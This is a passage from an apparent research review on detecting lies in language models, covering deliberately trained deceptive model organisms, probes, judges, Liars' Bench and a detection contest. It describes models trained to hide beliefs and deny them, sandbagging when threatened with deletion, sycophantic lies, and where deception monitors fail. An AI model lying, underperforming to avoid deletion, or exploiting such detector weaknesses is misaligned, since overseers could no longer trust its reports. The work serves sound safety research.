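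Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about studying agents doing tasks, especially agents that exploit flaws in how the tasks are scored, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But realistic tasks also leave more room for innocent explanations of a false report, and much of the misbehaviour may be reflexive. Current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. A detector that catches this misbehaviour would still be useful, as long as nobody treats its success as evidence about strategic deception.

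The last workaround is to train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises. It may well, as many machine learning methods have generalised better than expected. But nobody can check whether it does without examples of strategic deception. A developer would need good evidence that the detector works before pausing a release because of its result, particularly if nothing seemed wrong with the model's behaviour.

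An appendix to the paper suggests using games that reward lying, which would avoid the need to label individual statements. Two equally good players should each win half the time, so if one gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector presumably provides useful information. This approach has practical difficulties too. In the party game Werewolf, for instance, a detector might only be recognising who the werewolf is. Current models also struggle to lie in games without a private scratchpad, and a player that could read its opponent's scratchpad would have little need for a detector.

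### The case for carrying on

A researcher who builds lie-detection tests publicly praised the paper. The researcher had found progress slow for the reasons it gives, but remained optimistic, mainly because of the first workaround. The researcher thinks that for many factual statements, though not all, there is a clear and measurable answer to whether a model believes them, so it should be possible to detect when a model says something it believes is false. The researcher's own team initially got this wrong in one of its papers and corrected it after criticism from the DeepMind group.

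This is convincing for simple facts such as the capital of France, which a model will state in the same way in almost any neutral setting. It is less convincing for the beliefs that auditors care about most, such as whether a model has a hidden goal. Researchers cannot count on a model to answer that question honestly even in a neutral setting, and they have no independent record of the truth.

### Building liars with known beliefs

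Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to produce better examples. They first reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms, which are models that other researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly. They found limited evidence that most of these models believe the opposite of what they say. For several families, the original researchers had checked only that the bad behaviour occurred. The researchers who trained one set to underperform on tests had written that the models probably don't think of themselves as underperforming.

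Many of these organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about its own behaviour are unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours it hadn't been trained to have. It gave false confessions in response to between 17.5% and 20% of the questions about each behaviour, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. A model's confessions are poor evidence of what it believes if it also confesses to things it doesn't do.

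They also audited the bioweapons test in Liars' Bench. An automated check disagreed with the answer listed as correct in 34% of the transcripts labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 66% of lies and pass only 87% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of about 0.77. The checker also makes mistakes, so the real effect may be smaller.

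The team then trained 13 model organisms of its own, using two versions of Qwen that reason in text before answering. They cover seven hidden behaviours:

- inventing academic citations in answers about AI safety
- giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic
- subtly promoting itself over other models
- steering users away from requests that could increase animal suffering
- secretly assuming that the user is female
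- secretly assuming that the user is male
- deliberately making mistakes on maths questions in English

All seven were trained on both versions of Qwen, except for one that wouldn't lie consistently on the older version.

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing what the model should do and how to deny it. Claude 4.7 Opus generated about 2,000 questions, and Qwen answered them with the prompt in place. The researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the rest, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on the results without the system prompt. If a user asks the fine-tuned model whether they are male or female, it reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing this, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

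Because the training included the reasoning, the model might have memorised a script about having a belief. So the researchers gave the gender and maths organisms new tasks where the belief was relevant but wasn't asked about. One was to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. On such tasks, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief 60% of the time with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. An earlier organism in Liars' Bench, trained to assume that the user is male, did so 49% of the time. On 94% of new maths problems, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't score 100%, because it could often give a suitable answer without using the belief. These results are good evidence that the models learned more than a script, but they don't prove that a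 model held the belief each time it lied.

### What four detectors could find

Cooney and colleagues built a larger test from general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answered each one under a prompt that encouraged honesty and another that encouraged lying. The test uses 64 prompts of each kind, and half of those that encourage lying also tell the model to stick to its story if challenged. Some prompts involve roleplay and may change what the model believes, so the researchers trust the test mainly for comparing detectors with each other.

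The team tried four detectors. The first was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and answer but not its system prompt. The second was the Apollo probe, based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work, which reads the model's activations during its answer. The third was a new probe, called Did-You-Lie, which reads the activations as the model answers yes or no when asked whether it lied in its last message. The fourth was Pacchiardi and colleagues' classifier, which uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The team trained the probes and the classifier separately for each model, and set their thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

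When prompts told models to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The comparison covered 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors. This is encouraging because it suggests that more capable models may represent their own honesty more clearly.

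The results for the trained organisms were much worse. The table gives median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, but it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not (AUROC 0.75). Part of the problem was therefore the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. An auditor with some labelled lies from the same model could choose a better threshold, but would also have less need for a detector.

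To find out why the scores fell, the team gave the original system prompt for the gender behaviour to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored at about chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so the fine-tuning probably caused its failure on the trained version.

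### Why the judge did well

Only the judge that read the chain of thought still performed well on the trained model organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the training may have favored this judge, because Cooney and colleagues used only transcripts whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies and writes down what it really believes before 60 of them. A judge that catches 95% of those 60 and 10% of the other 40 catches 57 + 4 = 61 lies. If researchers can verify the model's belief only where the model has written it down, they can test the judge only on the 60, so the judge appears to catch 95% of lies. The test doesn't measure how often models lie without first writing down what they believe, and it doesn't include models that try to make their reasoning look innocent.

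The problem extends beyond the chain of thought. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection, so they can verify only examples of lies that some existing method can expose. Cooney and colleagues don't know how much this distorts the results for other detectors. A model that states its belief openly in its reasoning may also be easier for a probe to read, in which case even the probes' poor scores would be too high. But if some of the model organisms didn't hold the belief when they denied it, the probes were right not to flag those answers and the scores are too low.

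The model organisms also differ from the models that people worry about. The researchers trained them to imitate the effect of a system prompt, whereas a deployed model might learn to lie at any stage of training, in pursuit of its own goals. All 13 come from two closely related models, and none was trained to evade a detector. The AI Security Institute's team concludes that existing detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

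The labelling problem is less serious for their weak hope, which is that a detector will be one useful auditing tool among several. Researchers then only need to show that a model did something harmful, and the record of its work is often enough.

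## Whether detectors that read a model's internals generalise

If deception is a natural category, a probe trained on some kinds of lie should recognise others, provided the transcripts containing lies have been correctly identified. Researchers test this by training a probe on one set of transcripts and scoring it on another. Good transfer between the sets would suggest that a modest collection of examples is enough to train a detector. Poor transfer is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the lies have little in common or that the training examples were badly chosen.

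### Training a probe on paired prompts

Ideally, the deceptive and honest examples in a training set would differ in nothing except honesty. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues approximated this with pairs of prompts, and many later studies have used the same recipe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the steps:

1. Write two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
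2. Put the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", after each prompt as if the model had written it.
3. Run the model over both transcripts and record its activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. Leaving those out keeps the probe from learning whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Average the recorded activations into one list of numbers, h. Label it y = 1 after the deceptive prompt and y = 0 after the honest one.

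As before, the probe's output is p = σ(w · h + b), and training searches for the w and b that minimise

L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum penalises wrong answers, especially confident ones. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in a few hundred examples. Ignoring that term, each training step adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w. For a deceptive example with p = 0.3, the step adds a multiple of 0.7h, which raises the score of anything with similar activations. For an honest example with p = 0.4, the step subtracts a multiple of 0.4h.

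A simpler kind of probe uses the difference between the two group averages, w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest), instead of fitting w. With either method, w points towards whatever separates the groups, which need not be deception.

### Two explanations for poor transfer

An invented example shows why we can conclude little from one failed transfer test. Suppose a model's activations consist of three numbers, and researchers have three datasets of lies, A, B and C. The first three rows of the table give the average change that lying makes to the activations in each dataset. The other rows give the average gap between the scores that difference-of-means probes assign to lies and to honest answers.

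| | One category, misleading examples | Several categories |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of lying in A | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Effect of lying in B | (1, −3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Effect of lying in C | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Train on A, test on B | −8 | 0 |
| Train on A and B, test on A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Train on A and B, test on B | 1 | 0.5 |
| Train on A and B, test on C | 1 | 0 |

In the middle column, every lie raises the first number by 1. The lies in A are also more theatrical than the honest answers, which raises the second number, while the lies in B are plainer, which lowers it. A probe trained on A relies mainly on theatricality, so it inverts on B, scoring honest answers above lies. Training on both sets cancels out theatricality and leaves the feature that all the lies share.

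In the right-hand column, lies A and B have no feature in common, but a probe trained on both still detects both because it adds their separate features together. A probe trained on A can therefore fail on B, and a probe trained on both can succeed on both, whether or not the lies share a feature. Distinguishing these two explanations requires testing the probe on a kind of lie that was missing from its training data.

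### The first probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on one-sentence facts and tested them on much more complex deception, such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Natarajan and colleagues report that the probes reached AUROCs above 0.96 on such datasets. Cooney and colleagues' later correction concerned where to set the threshold, so it doesn't affect how well the probes ranked the cases.

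This result was encouraging. The training examples were very simple and none involved a goal, a victim or a cover-up, so the probes seemed to have learned something general.

They also sometimes flagged completely honest replies. Natarajan and colleagues cite Levy's 2024 investigation of an earlier probe trained on similar pairs. The probe caught most lies but also reacted to many other things, and it seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Such a probe could do well on an insider-trading story because the dishonest replies read more like fiction.

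### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale with Liars' Bench, released in November 2025. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies written by the four models under test: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. According to a *Literature Review* of the paper, the benchmark sorts lies by object of belief and by reason for lying. The object of belief is what the lie is about, either the outside world or the model itself. The reason for lying is either an instruction in the prompt or a tendency the model acquired in training.

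*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probes did badly. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, probes trained on paired prompts had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of the datasets.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a better-designed probe would help. They tried six kinds of probe on four of the datasets, reading Mistral's internals at two depths. The table gives AUROCs for the standard linear probe and, as a ceiling, for a probe trained on half of each test dataset and scored on the other half.

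| Lie | Linear probe, 20% depth | Linear probe, 66% depth | Ceiling, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Averaged over all datasets and depths, the six kinds of probe scored between 0.41 and 0.48, against 0.93 for the ceiling. One kind could combine features in pairs, which a linear probe can't do, but it averaged only 0.42, so the simplicity of linear probes was not the main problem. The activations contained enough information to separate the classes, although a probe trained on the test dataset can also use differences in topic.

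The score of 0.13 is far below the score of about 0.5 that the probe would probably have got if it had found nothing in common between the two kinds of lie. It seems to have learned a feature that accompanies lying in its training data but honesty in the test, like theatricality in the invented example. Reversing the probe's verdicts would have given 0.87, but a developer would need labelled examples of the kind of lie in the test to know that the probe was inverted.

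### Whether one probe can cover every lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompt pairs, facts, layers and choices of tokens to find out which of these matters most. The wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

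The researchers conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular false content. The topic of a lie seems to matter little. In *Rift* (2026), probes on a small Qwen model transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history. But every lie followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template. The prompt result is similarly uncertain, because changing the prompts changes everything the model is told about its role, including its tone.

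Natarajan and colleagues then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and compared the probes on ten datasets.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Single best probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on part of the MASK benchmark, where a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697 and the generic probe scored 0.374. In one example, a model speaking for Boeing gave a truthful answer about known software problems in the 737 MAX. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied. A probe for overt lies rated it honest.

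The 0.797 is too high an estimate of what a developer could achieve, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing the results. Some of the picks would have won by luck, but luck doesn't explain all of them. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, that probe also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a probe chosen at random from the 16.

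They also generated new transcripts for each of the 16 kinds of deception. For 8 of the kinds, the probe for that kind ranked among the top three, compared with about 3 expected by chance. This is evidence that the kinds differ, but hardly that they are 16 separate categories. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.85.

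The paper advises organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. This is sensible for a known threat, such as an agent that conceals failed tests, but less helpful to an auditor looking for a kind of lie that nobody has seen yet.

### What a perfect score can hide

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. On new questions from the same dataset, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked the models to give their honest and deceptive answers in one of eight styles, including pirate, sarcastic and robotic. The average AUROC fell to 0.76 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.49 on the largest, which is no better than guessing.

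Adding four of the styles to the training data seemed to fix this. The new probe for the largest model scored 0.98 on the other four styles. Kumar concludes that the weakness came from narrow training data.

Varied training data explains only part of this improvement, however, because the new probe also read a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained without any styles already scored 0.92 on the same four unseen styles. Varied data raised the score from 0.92 to 0.98, and Kumar attributes the rest of the improvement to the choice of layer. The result still supports varied training, but the original collapse in score is weaker evidence about what the model represents than it first appears.

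Kumar's near-perfect scores may not show that the probe detects lies. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to deceive, so it may not have lied. Kumar scored these examples separately from the successful lies on two of the models. The AUROC was at least 0.998 for both groups, so the probe was detecting the deceptive instruction, whether or not a lie followed. This might still be useful if the instruction creates an intention to deceive and the probe detects that intention. But a model that deceives for its own reasons has no such instruction in its prompt, and where there is one, a monitor could read the prompt instead.

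Probes also transferred poorly between different kinds of lie. On the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored 0.15 on lies from MASK. One trained on roleplay scored 0.77 on the factual lies but 0.22 on MASK. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the test data didn't solve the problem.

Kumar takes these results to rule out a single direction for deception in the activations. A further argument for this uses principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most, ranked by the amount of variation. A probe limited to the first component scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while one using five components scored above 0.90. But an ordinary linear probe also measures activations along a single direction, w, and it scored at least 0.998. The test therefore shows only that w isn't the direction in which activations vary most, not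 that deception needs several directions. The failures of transfer are better evidence for Kumar's conclusion.

### Restricting what a probe can use

If probes fail because they rely on misleading features, removing those features should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on roleplay lies and tested it on sandbagging and two versions of the insider-trading scenario. The table omits one of those versions because an ordinary probe already did well on it.

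| Features available to the probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components selected with labelled test-scenario lies | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components selected by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

For the middle row, the researchers searched the first 100 principal components of the roleplay data for the ones that improved performance on the new scenario, and found that between 8 and 15 were enough. The search used labelled examples from that scenario, but the probe's weights came entirely from the roleplay data. So the roleplay data contained a contrast that carries over to other lies, but ordinary training had mixed it with features that don't carry over.

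The method in the last row used a language model to judge whether the contrast between the roleplay examples at the two extremes of each component seemed general, which requires no examples of the new kind of lie. It closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, the test least like the training data.

The experiment supports the idea of a shared category, but only five components were selected for more than one of the three test scenarios. Much of what helped with one kind of lie therefore wasn't needed for another.

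Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, instead restricted the probe to the main directions in which a model's activations differ between roles. They had two small Llama models play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, then averaged the activations for each role to find these directions. Probes that could read only the first three directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets, though some did worse on new examples from their own dataset.

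### Lies in the same words

Al Zami and colleagues applied the persona method to the four models in Liars' Bench. On Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary probes averaged 0.98 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.73 on the others. The researchers added ten roles that involve knowing things and admitting or denying it, then used the difference between the average deceptive role and the average honest role as a detector. It scored 0.92 without training on any of the test lies. It also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma but failed on Qwen, where it scored 0.45. Getting Qwen to stay in role more reliably made little difference.

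The most instructive results come from the dataset in which models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies there are denials of knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are. A rule that flags every denial would therefore catch 90% of the lies and 7% of the honest answers, which gives an AUROC of

(0.90 + 0.93) / 2 ≈ 0.92

without reading any activations. A detector built only from the new roles behaved much like this rule. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

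To remove this shortcut, the researchers kept only the replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. None of the three main persona detectors did better on them than the best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions.

A different detector did better. The researchers asked the AI assistant Claude Opus to write 60 questions that the model being tested could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details that no one had recorded. They put the same denial after every question as the model's reply, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The resulting detector measures whether the model knows the answer, and its training set contains no lies that the model told. The table compares its score on identically worded denials with the score that only 2.5% of random directions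 exceeded.

| Model | Knowledge detector | Top 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The researchers had to rebuild the test for Qwen and Gemma. The Gemma version contains only 34 lies, too few to settle the matter.

When this detector works, it detects that the model knows an answer it denies knowing, so it doesn't need a feature for deception. A detector could catch the agent with the failed tests in much the same way. But the lies and honest denials compared here are answers to different questions, so the detector may be responding partly to how hard or obscure a question is.

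Even detectors that were good at ranking lies above honest answers missed more than half of the lies on average when false alarms were kept rare. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on average for any model.

### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran Aletheia's Quest, a month-long contest to build lie detectors. EleutherAI, an AI research group that competed, reports that 30 teams signed up and 19 submitted detectors. The lies came from Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 billion to 120 billion parameters, many fine-tuned to lie in particular styles. Black-box detectors could query the suspect model and use a small trusted model as a judge, while white-box detectors could also read the suspect model's activations.

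Teams could see their scores on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, but not the datasets themselves. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three model families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge, text only | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' standard probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Organisers' probe on a follow-up question | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
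| EleutherAI, text and internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Scores varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Iris, the standard probe scored 0.95 for Qwen but 0.48 for Nemotron. EleutherAI's entry relied mostly on the trusted judge, which answered the question itself and then checked the suspect's claims one by one, and reading the suspect's internals added little. The team SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track.

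EleutherAI's team also trained more than ten linear probes during the contest. Afterwards, it tested the five it still had on a wide range of deception datasets. Each did very well on at least one dataset and inverted on at least one other. The team's final entry used one probe, and only for transcripts with tool calls in which the judge had found no factual claim to check.

Text-only methods succeeded partly because of the kinds of lies in the contest. Many were false statements of fact, like the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country, which a judge can catch without learning anything about the suspect's beliefs. Judges also did better than chance at telling false denials of knowledge from true ones. EleutherAI paired the same Gemma reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one", with 60 questions that Gemma could answer and 60 that it couldn't. Three judges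 reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, and checking whether a judge could answer the question itself gave about 0.82. Models can answer many of the same questions, so if a judge can answer one, Gemma probably can too.

Another reason for caution about the knowledge detector is that a detector can score about 0.8 on identical denials without reading the suspect model's internals, though the two experiments used different questions.

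Al Zami and colleagues tried their methods on eight of the ten datasets from the final, hidden test. An ordinary probe trained on paired prompts averaged 0.784, which would have placed it fifth among 30 published entries. Their detector that combined the persona and knowledge directions averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th. So the ordinary probe worked fairly well on new lies, but the refinements that helped on Liars' Bench made results worse on these datasets. The winning white-box entry on the hidden test used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

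### One category or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested the two readings most directly in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical claims. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, and fairly often also worked well on lies told to achieve a goal.

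The same probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To test these, the researchers asked the model a science or maths question neutrally, then asked again while claiming to be an expert who believed a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to agree. The probes also failed when the model made true statements while pretending to be dishonest. The researchers count those statements as lies because they go against what the user expects, but the model takes them to be true, so this failure is little evidence about how well the probes detect ordinary lies.

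A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of lie often fails to find it. But they tested the combined probe on new examples of the same kinds of lie, and both columns of the invented example pass that test. Their follow-up experiment doesn't settle the question. Pushing a smaller Llama model's activations along most of the specialised directions made the model slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but pushing them along the general direction made it slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specialised ones, in which case it would work as a detector without corresponding to anything the model uses.

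Some of the geometric evidence for separate categories is weaker than it looks. Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), probes for sycophancy and for lying had a cosine of only about 0.1. When the researchers used a smaller set of shared features, however, transfer between the two reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Gemma. Ying and colleagues explain how this can happen. Activations hardly vary in most directions, and weights in those directions have almost no effect on a probe's scores. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

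cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so they look like opposites. But if the first activation has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.001 and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (1 − 0.025)/(1 + 0.025) = 0.95, and the probes give nearly the same scores. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine for 56%.

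The best evidence for a shared category comes from testing probes on a kind of lie left out of their training. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on Llama using five of six datasets at a time and tested each probe on the sixth. These probes averaged 0.85, or 0.92 excluding the denials of hazardous knowledge, compared with 0.73 for probes trained on a single dataset. If the datasets had nothing in common, training on more of them wouldn't have helped on a new one.

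*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found something similar on Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the lies were instructed, while others were spontaneous responses to scenarios that only gave the model a reason to deceive. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on the instructed ones, and one trained on the instructed lies scored up to 0.918 on the spontaneous ones. The instructed examples were less useful for distinguishing kinds of deception. A classifier trained on them to sort answers into fabrications, omissions and honest replies recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

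The inversions, the effect of adding styles and the gains from selecting components all suggest that poor training data explains a good deal of the early failure. Even with more varied data, sycophantic lies and denials of knowledge remain hard to detect from examples of other lies, and a method that works on three models can fail on a fourth. Deception in these models seems to consist of overlapping kinds, with plain false statements among the most central.

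This is roughly what one would expect of a natural category without a definition, where a learner does best on typical members. But the cases that auditors worry about may not be typical. A model that hides a dangerous ability by saying "I don't know" is telling the kind of lie that probes have been worst at detecting. Training can also make a model's lies less typical. Probes for other kinds of falsehood scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in Llama 3.3 70B before its chat training, but 0.62 in the finished version. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend training probes on the most varied data available, without assuming that it covers every new kind of deception.

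## Whether models can learn to spot lies from text

A language model can judge whether a transcript contains a lie from the text alone, without reading activations. It has already learned from a huge amount of human writing about lies, so a few thousand labelled examples might be enough to make it a good detector. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), working with researchers at Anthropic, tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They suspected that earlier detectors had generalised badly because their training lies were off-policy, so they collected lies from the same models that they then trained as detectors.

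### Collecting and labelling the lies

The researchers devised 12 settings that push a model to say something it otherwise wouldn't, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The table describes the main kinds.

| Kind of lie | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual | A family's public representative denies a relative's criminal conviction, which the model confirms when asked neutrally |
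| Sandbagging | A chess model plays a bad move after a warning that it will be deleted if its rating passes 1200 |
| Unfaithful reasoning | A model picks a wrong answer because a star marks it, then justifies the choice without mentioning the star |
| Roleplay | A drug company's spokesperson blames a recall on packaging, although the prompt mentions contamination |
| Sycophancy | A model drops its own answer to agree with a mistaken user |

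Other settings tested whether a model judges a statement differently when it is presented as its own (self-sycophancy), and whether the model defends a lie under questioning. The researchers also added some off-policy examples from earlier datasets.

The researchers found possible lies using MASK's method of comparing a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed these cases with access to the correct answers and changed about 25% of the labels.

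Sycophancy was a large part of the problem. Suppose a model is unsure about 100 questions, and when it answers them again, ten answers switch to option A and ten to option B by chance. If the user favours A, a rule that counts every switch to A as a lie will record ten lies, even though the user's opinion had no effect. The original labels probably contained many such mistakes. The review changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy.

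The revised labels aren't certain either. When a person checked ten examples of each main kind, GPT-5 agreed with them on all ten sycophancy examples but only seven of the ten unfaithful-reasoning examples. GPT-5 was also instructed to compare statements with the evidence, not to infer intent, and to count omissions, exaggerations and evasions as lies. The detectors were therefore learning a broader category than statements a model believes to be false.

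### Asking without training

Before training anything, the researchers asked models to judge transcripts of their own lies and honest answers. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models scored close to chance. Cooney and colleagues also found that prompted lies from more capable models were easier to detect.

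One prompt showed a model the conversation and asked "Did you lie?" Another presented the conversation as a transcript and asked whether "the assistant" was lying. Asking about the assistant worked better for models of every size.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character. The chess model that lost on purpose to avoid deletion still has a reason to lie when someone asks whether it lied. Asking a model about a transcript that isn't its own may remove that reason. An outside reader also doesn't need to know what caused an answer, because it can compare the answer with the rest of the transcript.

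However, the prompts differed in other ways. The "Did you lie?" prompt required an immediate one-letter answer, while the prompt about the assistant let the model reason before giving a score from 1 to 100. A second pair of prompts both allowed reasoning, but their layout and answer format still differed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from replacing "you" with "the assistant".

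*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, also found that quoting a transcript worked better than asking a follow-up question. Telling the model that it had written the transcript didn't help. If models have special knowledge of why they said something, they don't seem to have used it here.

### What fine-tuning added

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models because these had room to improve. The detector read a transcript and answered with one letter, A for a lie and B for the truth. They trained it on half of the lie types, using about 5,000 examples per type or group of types, and tested it on both halves.

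| Detector | Lies in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, before fine-tuning | Types later used in training | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | The same types | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | Types left out of training | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompt only | Its own lies | 0.98–0.99 |

On the types of lie left out of training, the fine-tuned detector barely beat the same model given only a prompt. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither further training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap. By contrast, a wider mix did help probes on Llama with an unfamiliar kind of lie. The comparison with Qwen isn't exact, because each model judged its own lies and Qwen's may have been easier to recognise.

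Some detectors did work on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. One trained on false claims of being unable to do a task involving ASCII (plain keyboard characters) also worked well on deliberately bad chess. Both are forms of sandbagging, which means pretending to lack an ability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie could barely recognise sandbagging.

A detector trained on factual lies failed on roleplay, although both sets came from MASK. Examples from the two sets can look alike. A family's representative asked about a conviction and a drug company's spokesperson asked about a recall are both protecting a client, but the conviction is in the model's training data, while the recall appears only in the prompt. Other roleplay tasks, such as continuing a conspiracy theorist's essay, look quite different from the factual lies. Overall, surface similarity between two settings predicted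 how well a detector would transfer better than the researchers' own categories did.

Without the right test, it can be hard to notice that a detector relies on misleading surface features. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained sandbagging detectors on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a passage. The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

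### Why training may have failed

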